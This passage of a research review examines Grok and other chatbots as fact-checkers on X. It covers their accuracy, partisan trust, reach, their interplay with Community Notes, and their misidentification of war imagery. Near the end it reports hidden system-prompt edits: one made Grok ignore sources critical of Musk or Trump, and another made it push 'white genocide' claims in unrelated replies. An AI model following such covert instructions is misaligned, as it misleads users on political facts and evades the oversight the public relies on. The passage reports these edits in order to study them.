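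Timing probably matters too. Wack and Warren found that Grok took a median of 59 seconds to reply to a request. Researchers who test the model later may be giving it access to news reports and fact-checks that did not exist when the user asked. This would especially help with recent events, which DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) identified as a weakness of the bot. Since February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact has avoided this problem by questioning Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT just before it publishes each article, and it has found multiple errors.

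The company's hidden instructions and choice of search tools can also change the answer. Сизов's *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (2026) describes a 2026 study in which Convovo, a research and design studio, asked Grok 4.7 through its API whom to vote for in almost 500 American elections and insisted on one name. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, whereas the consumer app refused to answer. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, even through the API. The researchers also found that some requests contained extra instructions they had not written. The study tested voting recommendations rather than fact-checks, but the same model gave quite different answers depending on how people reached it and whether it could search.

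These explanations are hard to separate after the fact. Researchers could separate them by sending each post to the API at the moment a user tags the bot, using the user's exact words, and then changing one condition at a time. Until someone does this, a good score through the API is weak evidence that the answers people receive on X are accurate.

Newer versions of a bot are not always more accurate. The Decoder reports that Perplexity rejected every false claim in an August 2024 test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, but repeated almost half of them a year later. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested several chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. In *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, Huo (2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.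 Renault and colleagues studied only requests from 2025, and several newer models have since replaced Grok-3.

### Effects on belief

Renault and colleagues tested how fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity affect people's beliefs about claims in a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans. They compared the two bots' fact-checks with and without the bot's name. Seeing a fact-check made people's beliefs meaningfully more accurate, and the effect was similar in size to those in studies of professional fact-checkers.

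Glauser describes one such study, where Martel and Rand showed true and false headlines to more than 14,000 Americans. Warning labels from fact-checkers reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28% and sharing of them by about 25%. These are relative reductions, so if 40 in 100 people believed a headline without a label, about 29 would believe it with one. Comparisons between experiments are only approximate, because some claims are easier to correct than others and a label is much shorter than a bot's reply. A label also appears on the post itself, whereas many people who see a post on X will never see the bot's reply.

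Renault and colleagues got a more encouraging result than DeVerna and colleagues, who found no improvement in discernment with ChatGPT's verdicts from 2023. Participants in the newer experiment saw verdicts from bots that can search the web and that confirm true claims much more often than ChatGPT did. Better models are the most likely explanation for the difference, but not a certain one, because the two studies also used different claims and presented the verdicts differently.

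An average effect also hides the harm from wrong verdicts, which made people doubt true headlines in the earlier experiments with ChatGPT and GPT-5.1. Replies on X often give readers little to help them tell a wrong verdict from a right one. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or included a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% offered no support. Better sourcing would let doubtful readers check the answer, but it might not change how persuasive the replies are, since Stoeckel and colleagues found that adding a link to a correction made no detectable difference.

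### Partisan reactions to Grok

Republicans and Democrats responded differently when Renault and colleagues told them that a fact-check came from Grok. The researchers found no such split when they named Perplexity, which suggests that participants were reacting to Grok's reputation rather than to AI in general. Republicans were presumably more willing to accept Grok's answers, given who uses each bot.

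Grok replies on X from an account with its own name and picture, so readers always know who is answering. The results from participants who knew the bot's identity are therefore the better guide to its effect on the platform. They also mean that a Democrat who distrusts Musk may dismiss a correct answer from Grok and accept the same one from Perplexity, so X could not easily solve the problem by making Grok more accurate.

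Grok's political reputation may have little to do with what it writes. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes a large study of how Americans perceive political bias in AI, covering the major models released by late summer 2025. Participants rated Grok's answers to contentious political questions as the most left-wing of any model's. Yet Republicans on X were choosing Grok for their fact-checks that same year. Convovo later found a newer model recommending Republicans, which suggests that Grok's politics can also change between versions or kinds of question.

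Experiments that label a fact-check only as the work of AI have found less consistent partisan differences. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) found in three experiments with 3,978 people that fact-checks still helped readers tell true claims from false ones when they knew AI had been involved. CU Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) reports two experiments in the United States and Britain in which AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and often gave more weight to the reputation of the news source.

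An experiment described in LSE USAPP's *AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement* (2025) points in a different direction, as its title indicates. But it concerned engagement with misinformation, and people may stop engaging with a post without changing their minds about it. The experiments in the CU Boulder report also used news from 2020 and 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Participants asked to imagine an AI fact-checker in 2020 couldn't compare it with Grok or ChatGPT, so the results may not apply well to people who now know these products and their owners.

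The chatbots' perceived political leaning had only a modest effect in the study by He, Horne and Nevo, perhaps because participants spent time discussing each headline. Someone scrolling past a reply from Grok may read only its name and the first few words, so its perceived leaning may matter more.

### Why the bots rate Republicans' posts as inaccurate more often

Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. Republicans' posts were also about twice as likely to attract a fact-checking request, according to Rand. Republican users also asked about Republicans' posts more often than about Democrats', so the difference in requests does not come only from Democrats using the bots against their opponents.

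Republicans on X may simply share more false claims than Democrats. Renault and colleagues note that earlier studies found the same difference, whether the judges were professional fact-checkers or ordinary people. Renault (2025) analyzed English-language Community Notes from January 2023 to June 2024 and found that 63% of notes rated helpful were on Republicans' posts and 37% on Democrats'. The difference was much smaller among all proposed notes. This is useful evidence because a note is rated helpful only if contributors who usually disagree approve it, and that requirement widened the gap.

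But those figures are shares of notes, so they don't measure how often each party's posts are wrong. If Republicans had written 63% of the political posts on X, the same figures would show no difference in accuracy between the parties. To compare error rates, researchers need to know how many posts each side wrote and how many people saw them, since a post that nobody sees won't get a note.

The difference could also come from which posts users choose to ask about. Suppose Republicans and Democrats each write 1,000 posts, of which 100 are false. Users ask a bot about 50 false and 50 true posts from Republicans, and 25 false and 50 true posts from Democrats. The bot would then rate 50% of the queried Republican posts false and 33% of the Democratic ones, even though both parties were equally accurate. Asking about one party more often would not create this gap by itself. Users would also have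 to be better at picking out that party's false posts, perhaps because those posts spread further or made more obviously dubious claims.

The study's timing may also have affected which posts users asked the bots to check. The data begin just after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, when claims by and about Republicans dominated American political news. That could explain much of the difference in the number of requests, but it is a weaker explanation for why the bots rated more of the posts inaccurate.

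The remaining possibility is that the bots are biased. In the study that Free Systems describes, even Democrats perceived a left-wing slant in almost all AI models' answers to contentious questions. A bot might also rely on news outlets that are more critical of Republicans. Grok shows the same pattern as Perplexity even though its owner has tried to make it less progressive, which is some evidence against bias. Hvylya's *Musk Tried to Build an Anti-Woke AI* reports the philosopher Dan Williams' view that Grok's verdicts still stay close to those of experts. But the two bots' verdicts are not independent, because developers train such models on much of the same text and both bots search much of the same web.

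Differences in factual accuracy probably explain at least part of the gap, because it appears in ratings by fact-checkers, politically mixed raters and two competing bots. These sources could all share some bias, but it is hard to attribute the Community Notes result to a left-wing bias. Renault and colleagues' data cover only posts that someone chose to query or annotate, so they cannot show how large the gap would be among all posts.

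A more direct test for bias would compare the bots' mistakes on each party's posts. If Grok wrongly called true Republican posts false more often than true Democratic ones, the difference would come from Grok, regardless of what each party shared. The 188 fact-checked posts are too few for this test. Even if they were split equally by party and accuracy, each group would have only 47 posts, and chance could shift Grok's error rate in each group by up to about 14 percentage points either way.

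## What people ask Grok to check and who sees the answers

Even accurate replies from Grok can correct only the posts that people ask about, and only for those who read the answers. Bobek and colleagues examined both limits by sampling Grok's replies from its first twelve weeks as a public bot on X, 7 March to 28 May 2025, and matching each reply to the post that prompted it. The user wanted Grok to verify something in 17.8% of the 169,137 pairs. Half of the replies had 44 views or fewer.

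### What people want from Grok

Bobek and colleagues used a language model to sort the prompts by purpose. General questions, such as who appears in a picture, were the largest group (36.6%), followed by requests for verification. In another 12.5%, users debated with Grok or asked it to take a side, and 9.9% were humour. Two research assistants labelled 500 of the pairs, and their labels differed from the model's fairly often, so these percentages are approximate.

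In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) classified 21.7% of 41,735 interactions from August to November 2025 as fact-checking, well above the 7.6% in the data from Renault and colleagues. Renault and colleagues included every post that tagged a bot, whereas the other two teams included only prompts that Grok answered, which probably explains part of the difference.

About 80% of the prompts in the 2025 sample were replies within an existing thread, and Mei and colleagues found that fact-checking requests were more common deep in a conversation. In *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million posts from threads in which Grok took part, and found that people often ask it to settle political disputes. One user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates was the most competent and credible, and Grok chose Peter Obi. Grok posts opinions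 like this from the same account and in the same form as its fact-checks.

In the sample that Bobek and colleagues collected, 76.8% of users asked Grok something only once, and 1.46% asked five or more times. Repeat use is probably more common, because the sample covers only a small part of what people ask. Mei and colleagues counted 7.1 million posts tagging Grok in the last week of August 2025. If a sample contained one in twenty prompts, someone who asked Grok ten questions would have a 60% chance of not appearing in it and a 32% chance of appearing once. Nearly four in five of the ten-question users who did appear would look like one-time users.

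People who appeared more than once used Grok more for debate than one-time users did (18.6% of prompts, compared with 10.3%) and less for verification (15.0%, compared with 20.2%). Repeat users may care more about winning an argument than about whether a claim is true.

### Quick answers with few readers

Grok took a median of 2.68 minutes to reply in spring 2025, compared with the 59 seconds that Wack and Warren measured in early 2026. Most of the delay comes before anyone asks, since the median verification request arrived about six hours after the post it concerned, when many people may already have seen the post. Mei and colleagues found that Grok replied to 62% of the posts that tagged it, at a time when users who did not pay for X had stricter limits.

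Grok's replies continued to get few views after its first weeks. When Mei and colleagues checked replies again after 48 hours, half had 20 views or fewer. The posts people ask about get far more views. In the 2025 sample, those without a Community Note averaged about 957,000 views, though a few enormous posts raise that average, so it is not directly comparable with a median. Even under a post with 100,000 views, a reply with 44 views reaches at most one in about 2,300 of the post's viewers. Bobek and colleagues suggest that Grok's answers get few views because most of them are inside threads, where casual readers seldom look.

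A small number of Grok's replies reach many people. In the threads that Migliarini and colleagues collected, Grok's replies averaged 38.8 likes, compared with 54.5 for people's replies. Within the same thread, Grok's replies received an estimated 8.3% fewer likes and drew 37.5% fewer responses than people's. Users reposted and quoted Grok's replies, which shows them to new readers, about as often as they did people's. The few widely read replies may affect public understanding more than all the typical ones, so it would be useful to know whether they are more or less accurate than the rest.

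A displayed Community Note has a much better position, directly under the post, but most posts that people ask Grok about never get one. Wack and Warren looked for notes on 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about in January and February 2026, and only 3.3% had a displayed note. These notes typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, and only 5.7% of the posts with a displayed note had it before anyone asked Grok. They left out posts that were themselves replies because notes almost never cover them (one of 5,384 such replies had a displayed note).

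Grok gave at least 30,390 answers on the same 29,294 posts, so for most questioned posts, Grok's answer is the only check that X itself offers. Most of Grok's replies name no source, so readers who find the answer often have little to judge it by.

### True posts that people doubt

Because 51.4% of Grok's clear verdicts on these posts were "true", Wack and Warren conclude that people on X doubt accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones. The share varied little by subject, from 49.4% for posts on religion and identity to 58.3% for science and climate. In a survey of 1,000 American adults, the median guess for the overall share was between 45% and 54%, a range that includes the actual figure.

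The conclusion depends on Grok being right, or at least on its mistakes in each direction roughly cancelling out, which they may well do. When Wack and Warren used verdicts from Perplexity's Sonar model as the standard and counted each question separately, the share of true posts was 50.2%, with an interval from 46.3% to 54.3%. It is less certain that these questions express doubt, because someone who writes "is this true?" may be curious, hopeful or sarcastic. Leaving out the questions that seemed insincere raised the share to 53.2%, but a language model cannot reliably tell curiosity from doubt in three words.

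Rejecting a true claim can be as harmful as believing a false one, for example when someone ignores an accurate evacuation order because they think it is a hoax. Pfänder and Altay's review of 67 experimental articles, cited by Wack and Warren, found that people are worse at recognising true news than false news. Confirming true claims can help, as the human fact-checks did in the 2023 headline experiment.

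Professional fact-checkers seldom rate claims true. Wack and Warren calculated that 39 organisations had given that rating to only 8% of about 116,000 claims. Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or no, was an exception, with 73.7% of its verdicts "true". Fact-checkers choose what to check, and with a small staff it makes sense to choose damaging falsehoods. As a result, people who wonder whether an accurate post is true have few places to look, and a bot that answers whatever they ask can fill that gap.

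### How many true posts a bot would discredit

Such a bot will also call some true posts false. The table shows what might happen to 100 questioned posts. The totals for each verdict match Grok's verdicts in early 2026. To divide them into true and false posts, the example assumes that 16% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 20% of its "false" verdicts are wrong, and that 60% of the posts it rates mixed are true. These rates are only illustrative because they come from Sonar's judgements of 600 questions, and Sonar also makes mistakes and could not resolve every post.

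| Grok's verdict | Posts that are true | Posts that are false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| False | 8 | 30 | 38 |
| Mixed | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Declined to judge | not estimated | not estimated | 2 |

Grok would wrongly discredit 8 of the 54 true posts, or about 15%, and endorse 6 of the 44 false ones. It would fail to confirm another 12 true posts because it hedged. If Grok and Sonar share some mistakes, the real number of discredited true posts could be higher. If a third of Grok's "false" verdicts were wrong, that number would be about 13.

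Even so, a bot with these error rates would probably help true posts on balance. In He, Horne and Nevo's first study, a wrong "false" verdict lowered trust in a true headline about as much as a correct "true" verdict raised it. If readers of Grok's replies responded the same way, the 34 confirmations would raise trust about four times as much as the 8 mistakes lowered it, leaving aside the mixed verdicts. ChatGPT in 2023 confirmed three true headlines and discredited four, so with similar responses it would have lowered trust slightly more than it raised it. But readers of a short public reply may react differently from people who spend several minutes with a chatbot, and the people who wrote those eight posts would each have a public reply wrongly telling readers not to believe them.

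### Why Community Notes cannot confirm a true post

Contributors to Community Notes can write that a post is accurate, but X will show the note only to other raters, not to the public. Each note's author must classify the post as either "potentially misleading" or "not misleading". Wack and Warren examined the scoring code that X publishes and found that only notes calling a post misleading can qualify for public display, while both kinds can be rejected. A confirming note can therefore receive "Not Helpful" but never "Helpful" status, even if raters from opposing camps all approve of it.

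In the pilot, confirming notes could reach "Helpful" status, and two from 2021 still have it. X stopped giving confirming notes any status in March 2022, explaining that raters often said the post did not need a note. Later that year it began assigning them statuses again, but not "Helpful", which it says it plans to allow eventually.

X's explanation is partly convincing, because notes confirming obviously accurate posts would be clutter. It is less convincing for posts that people are already asking about, and the ratings do not strongly support it. In 2022, raters gave "note not needed" as a reason in 11.2% of their unhelpful ratings of confirming notes, compared with 49.4% of their unhelpful ratings of notes that called a post misleading.

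Contributors still wrote 2,981 confirming notes on the posts that Wack and Warren studied, or 27.3% of all notes on those posts. Raters found these notes helpful more often than notes that called a post misleading (60.6% of ratings compared with 50.0%). Wack and Warren suggest that platforms test publicly displaying confirming notes that meet the usual standards of evidence and agreement.

In their data, contributors wrote 1,046 of the confirming notes on posts that Grok judged true and 1,037 on posts that it judged false. Grok must have been wrong about some of the posts it judged false, but probably not about most of them. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) describes such notes as a way for contributors to argue that a post should not carry a note at all. Many confirming notes may therefore defend a post instead of verifying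 it. Raters viewed confirming notes slightly more favourably on posts that Grok judged false (62.2% of ratings were favourable) than on posts that it judged true (58.6%). The bridging algorithm might still reject notes that only one side likes, but these raw percentages do not show whether it would.

### Whether Grok draws people away from Community Notes

People who can get an answer from Grok in a minute may see less reason to request, write or rate a Community Note. The strongest evidence of this is a working paper by Zhou and Hou, which Indicator described. It found that the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below their projected trends after Grok arrived.

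This design can show that participation fell at about the time we would expect if Grok caused the drop. But the projection was based on three months that included Donald Trump's inauguration, when political posting was probably unusually heavy. If contributors were also unusually active then, participation would have fallen in the spring even without Grok.

Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that X briefly stopped showing notes in May 2025 and that the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. A week at that level would lower the average for Grok's first three months by about 3%, so the outage could explain only a small decline.

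Bobek and colleagues compared 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about. After adjusting for popularity, topic and other differences, they found that posts that attracted more questions were not significantly more or less likely to get a note request or a displayed note. They conclude that the two systems operate largely in parallel. Their supplementary analyses show a small positive link between questions to Grok and written notes, whereas one would expect a negative link if the questions discouraged people from writing notes on the same post.

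This seems to contradict Zhou and Hou, but both results could be true. If Grok led a tenth of contributors to give up on Community Notes, notes would become rarer on all posts, however many questions to Grok they had attracted, and a comparison between posts would miss the decline. The comparison also had no group without Grok, because every post in it had attracted at least one question. Bobek and colleagues say they cannot determine whether Grok affects how many corrections people make. Their result is evidence against the narrower idea that contributors who see Grok's answer under a post decide to leave that post alone.

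Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues followed contributors over a longer period, using data up to June 2026 in the revised version of their study. Of the people who wrote their first note in the first half of 2023, 46% were still writing a year later. The share fell to 40% for those who started in the second half of 2023, then to 34% and 31% for the two halves of 2024. The fall from 46% to 40% came before Grok could answer tagged posts, so Grok cannot have started the decline. It could have made the decline worse, as Mantzarlis suggested in Indicator, but the retention figures alone are not enough to separate Grok's effect from whatever was already driving people away.

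Discouragement is another possible cause, since about nine in ten notes never appear publicly. To test this, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared newcomers whose first note scored just above the threshold for display with those whose first note scored just below it. Such small differences in score are largely due to chance, so the comparison somewhat resembles an experiment. About 69% of those just below the threshold wrote another note. Having the first note displayed raised this by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3.3-point fall to a 23.5-point rise. Success may encourage newcomers, but the evidence is too weak to be sure. The comparison also provides little evidence about experienced contributors who give up after many rejections.

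The fall in note requests is the easiest to attribute to Grok of the four declines that Zhou and Hou found. People who request a note want someone else to check a post, and Grok will do that almost immediately. About 40,000 people a month write notes, and asking Grok is a poor substitute if they enjoy correcting a political opponent or seeing their own words under a popular post.

According to Wack and Warren, X now lets only paying subscribers get replies from Grok when demand is high, which may allow a better test of whether people use Grok instead of requesting notes. If note requests rose at those times among other users but not among subscribers, that would be much stronger evidence of substitution than a projected trend, because both groups would be reacting to the same news.

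## How Grok handled false war footage and why breaking news is hard for bots

Users ask reply bots many questions about breaking news before any fact-checker has looked at it. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) examined how Grok answered such questions in the first days of the Israel-Iran war in June 2025. When users asked about a fake video of a bombed airport, Grok confirmed it in some replies and denied it in others, occasionally within the same minute. By 2026 chatbots handled many recent text claims well, but they still often misidentified pictures and videos.

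### The airport video

DFRLab used a monitoring tool called Meltwater Explore to collect Grok's posts in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June. Grok published about 450,000 posts in those four days. GPT-4.1 classified nearly 130,000 of them as related to the conflict, and almost half of these were about verification questions, such as whether a video was old or AI-generated.

One AI-generated video showed a wrecked airport, supposedly Ben Gurion in Tel Aviv, and got more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it insisted it was real and challenged people to check with Grok. When he asked Grok, its reply contradicted him. Other users kept asking, tagging Grok 353 times and getting 312 replies.

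The replies differed on whether the video showed real damage and which airport it showed. Some placed it in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Others attributed the damage to a Houthi missile attack on Ben Gurion on 4 May. Grok also wrote that the video contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", when its only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31% of Grok's replies confirmed damage at Tel Aviv airport, and another 3% confirmed damage at a different airport. Most replies did not endorse the video, but anyone who disliked an answer could ask again. If each reply had an independent 31% chance of confirming the video, three requests would produce at least one confirmation about two thirds of the time (1 − 0.69³ ≈ 0.67). A screenshot of that reply would look like a fact-check to someone who had not seen the others.

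The earliest screenshot of the note dates from 2:39 pm, and Grok began citing it at 2:40. Grok used the note as evidence against the video in 67 replies, although a few later replies still treated the footage as real. News reports might also have improved by then, but the timing and the citations make it fairly clear that the note helped.

The 31% figure covers only one video, so it is not Grok's error rate for the whole war. Grok did better with a post, seen more than four million times, that said the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. DFRLab checked over 170 replies, and Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim, which was sensible because the rumour had no good evidence behind it.

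### How accurate news can support a fake picture

Grok also said several times that an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv was real. According to DFRLab, it relied on accurate reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those reports were evidence that Iran had attacked Israel, but not that this video showed an attack.

Google Lens, an image search tool, made a similar mistake after a train attack in Huntingdon, England, in November 2025. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery* (2025) describes an AI-generated image of an injured man in a carriage. The Google Lens AI summary called it a still from a BBC report and linked to a genuine BBC article about the attack. Grok told users that the image appeared to be a real photo.

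A text search finds reports about the event that a caption describes. To check the picture itself, a bot needs other evidence, such as an earlier copy, other footage of the same place or signs that a program generated it. In the first hours after an attack, there may be hundreds of reports about the event and no fact-check of the picture. A bot that treats those reports as evidence that the picture is real will tend to confirm fakes.

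Grok has also made the opposite mistake. In September 2025 it told some users that a Metropolitan Police video of a rally in London showed an anti-lockdown protest from 2020. According to Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the ‘Unite the Kingdom’ rally*, Grok gave other users the correct date many times and later acknowledged its error. As with the airport video, users got conflicting answers.

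### A protest video and an unapproved note

On 18 October 2025, the American news channel MSNBC broadcast aerial footage of a large "No Kings" protest against the Trump administration in Boston. Grok told many users that the footage came from the Women's March of January 2017 and that MSNBC was misleading its viewers, according to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* (2025). Two days later, Grok gave the correct date.

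Senator Ted Cruz claimed that MSNBC footage was from 2017 and accused Democrats of dishonestly sharing it, in a post that later disappeared from his account. The footage was real, and Jacobson and Tuquero (2025), in *Ted Cruz said MSNBC footage was from 2017*, used a television monitoring service to confirm when it aired and found similar views on five local stations. That's Nonsense attributes this and similar posts to Grok's replies, but Cruz's office did not answer questions about the claim, so he may have found it elsewhere.

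Grok's error apparently began with a proposed Community Note. The Alaska Current (2025) quotes BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, which found that an "experimental AI contributor" had proposed the note and that raters had not approved it. The note claimed that the footage was old, but its three links were about protests in Boston in 2017 and did not support the claim. Influencers then shared screenshots of the note together with Grok's replies. Readers would have seen these as two sources that agreed, when one had probably copied the other. PolitiFact (2025) also found that some of Grok's replies repeated the note's false claim.

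A note had improved Grok's answers in June, but raters had approved that one for public display. X could prevent a repeat of the October error by letting Grok use only displayed notes, but these usually appear hours after people start asking Grok. Alternatively, Grok could mention a proposed note, state clearly that raters have not approved it, and check its links before repeating the claim.

### Why a bot needs published evidence

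Chatbots can sometimes answer questions about recent news accurately. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories, typically within a day of publication. The questions covered two weeks in February 2026 and six languages. Grok 4 answered 95.0% correctly, just behind the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, at 95.6%.

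The BBC had already published the answer to every question, so the models only had to find it. When the researchers turned off web search, accuracy fell to between 51% and 61%. Random guessing among the five options would score 20%, so the models could evidently work out some answers from the wording. More than 70% of errors came from failing to find the right source, and models that found it almost always extracted the correct answer.

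The format also made the task easier than answering users on X, since accuracy was 16 to 17% lower on average when models had to write their own answers. Models that scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored 19% to 70% on questions with a subtly false premise, and one model accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Someone who asks Grok when missiles hit the airport in a fake video is asking this kind of question.

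In the first hours of a war, reliable reports may be scarce while false posts are plentiful. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a working paper by Morgan Wack, which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often under those conditions. The risk of error is especially high for a bot on X because it can draw on other users' posts, including ones that repeat the claim it is supposed to check.

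Web search has also made chatbots more willing to answer when they should perhaps decline. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false news claims in August 2024 and again a year later. The Decoder reports that the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, while the share on which they repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%. If the remaining answers were all correct, the chatbots debunked about 51% of the claims in 2024 and 65% in 2025. Among only the questions they answered, the share on which they repeated the false claim rose from about 26% to 35%.

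### The value of curated evidence

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, measured how much better models do when given evidence already assembled for them. They asked 15 models to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had given each claim. Some models relied on memory and others could search the web. The researchers also tested all 15 with summaries from a database of PolitiFact's articles.

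The researchers scored the models using macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each rating, they calculated precision (how often the model was right when it gave that rating) and recall (how many of the claims with that rating it identified). F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A model with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4 would have an F1 of 0.53, so a model cannot get a high score by giving a rating only in the clearest cases. Macro F1 is the simple average of the F1 scores for the six ratings.

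| Model | Memory only | Web search | Six curated summaries | Web search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Web search greatly improved the GPT models but not Gemini, which rarely cited any page. Models designed to reason at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average than comparable standard models. The curated summaries raised scores by an average of 233%, partly because the scores started low. GPT-4o mini did worse with search and summaries together than with summaries alone, so adding web material does not always help.

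Curated evidence would be less useful for a new rumour than these results suggest. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the six for 98% of claims, so the models mainly had to recognise it and copy its rating. Web search had a similar advantage, since GPT-4o's answers linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim 46% of the time. The benchmark therefore shows that a bot can pass on an existing fact-check quite reliably, as Cofacts does with stored answers, but not that it can investigate a claim itself.

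The models could also return "not enough information", but they often gave a rating when the right summary was missing. DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news, where this tendency would matter most. A curated database could still help in a war, because people reuse old footage and rumours, but it would not cover a video that someone generated that morning.

### Chatbots and false images in 2026

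The models in that benchmark are now old, but newer ones made similar mistakes when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026. Full Fact put neutral questions to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models, and recorded 39 major errors in the first five months of its tests. Grok described a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral as real, and identified a video of a fire in Saudi Arabia as footage of Tel Aviv. It mistook a fire in Glasgow for an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT placed the Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv too, gave a date and street name, and cited an Israeli news outlet as the source.

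Full Fact lists 33 errors that AI models made before it published its articles, 27 of them about pictures or videos. Grok made 23 of the 33, and other models made some of the same errors. We can't calculate an error rate from these counts because Full Fact did not say how many questions it asked. Fact-checkers had also chosen to investigate these claims, so they are probably harder than the average question on X.

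Full Fact asked the models again after publishing each article. All the models that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window now rejected it, and Grok used the Full Fact article to correct its answer about an AI-generated image of burning ambulances. But Grok still accepted as genuine a fake image of people forming a human chain at a power plant in Iran. In another case, it withdrew a quotation it had falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said he was not the mayor.

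Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims in a retest. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact contacted it, when the website could presumably find articles that did not exist when Full Fact asked its questions. The retest usefully shows that Gemini could use those articles, but it doesn't show how Gemini would have done on the first day. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had given the models links to social media posts instead of the image or video files, which is a fair objection if the test is used to judge how well ChatGPT can analyse a picture.

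Chatbots did better with text claims in a test by NPR and NewsGuard, debunking false stories about three quarters of the time. The test used 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran between December 2025 and July 2026, with one neutral and one leading question about each. In mid-July, researchers entered the questions by hand into six chatbots, including Grok, all of which could search the web.

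One of the stories falsely blamed Ukraine for Russia's shelling of a historic Ukrainian monastery. Every chatbot rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed it. An answer counted as a debunk only if it opened correctly, analysed the claim accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France because it presented the claim as fact and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph.

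### Why the results differ

NPR asked about events that can be searched for by name, and some of the stories had been online for months. Full Fact asked mostly about pictures, just before it published its own article. A chatbot could easily do well in NPR's test and badly in Full Fact's without having changed. Every story in NPR's test was also false, so a chatbot that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. That test cannot show whether the chatbots would recognise a genuine video, which Grok failed to do with the Boston protest.

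The choice of claims also affects comparisons over time. In June 2025, NewsGuard (2025) found that 28% of answers from 11 chatbots contained false information. The false claim the chatbots repeated most often was that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran during the war, so they also made mistakes on text claims from the same conflict. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a similar rate, just over 28%, for January 2026. The models had improved in the meantime, but NewsGuard tests them on new false claims each time, and the later claims may have been harder.

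The tests also differ in how much of an answer has to be correct. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, looked for any factual error in 12,542 answers about news and public affairs. Its *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one error in 43% of Grok's answers and 9% of ChatGPT's. Some errors were small, such as a share price off by a few dollars, so this is compatible with Grok's 95% in the multiple-choice test. AI judges marked the answers and agreed with Forum AI's human experts 86% of the time. The judges found errors in 44% of answers about breaking news and 26% of answers about subjects that change little, according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*. This comparison supports the idea that fresh news is harder, since the same chatbots and judges produced both figures.

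None of these 2026 tests used Grok's public replies on X, where questions are often vaguer and answers shorter. Grok's 2025 replies agreed with professional fact-checkers a little under 60% of the time on average, but that figure covers all kinds of claims. Someone would need to repeat DFRLab's study to get a good measure of how the reply bot handles war footage today.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

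A company can also change its bot's answers without training a new model. Each request to Grok comes with a system prompt, hidden instructions that tell the model how to behave. In February 2025, shortly before Grok began replying publicly on X, users of the Grok chatbot found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed on X that an employee had added it without approval, and xAI removed it. The instruction matters for fact-checking because it excluded sources based on what they concluded.

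The Associated Press reported that on 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to users who had asked about other subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

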